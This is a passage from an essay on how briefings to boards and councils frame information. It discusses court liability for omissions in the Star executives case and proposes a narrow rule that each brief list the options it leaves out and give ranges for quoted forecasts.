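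None of these rules sets a standard for framing. Courts can still punish some omissions afterwards, since the court found against two Star executives partly for what they failed to tell the board. That liability covers serious risks that managers knew about. It would be much harder to hold an officer liable for writing "some respondents" instead of "24 per cent", and a general duty to be "balanced" would leave people arguing about what balance means. A council could more easily adopt a narrow rule, such as requiring every brief to list the options it leaves out and give the range for any forecast it quotes.
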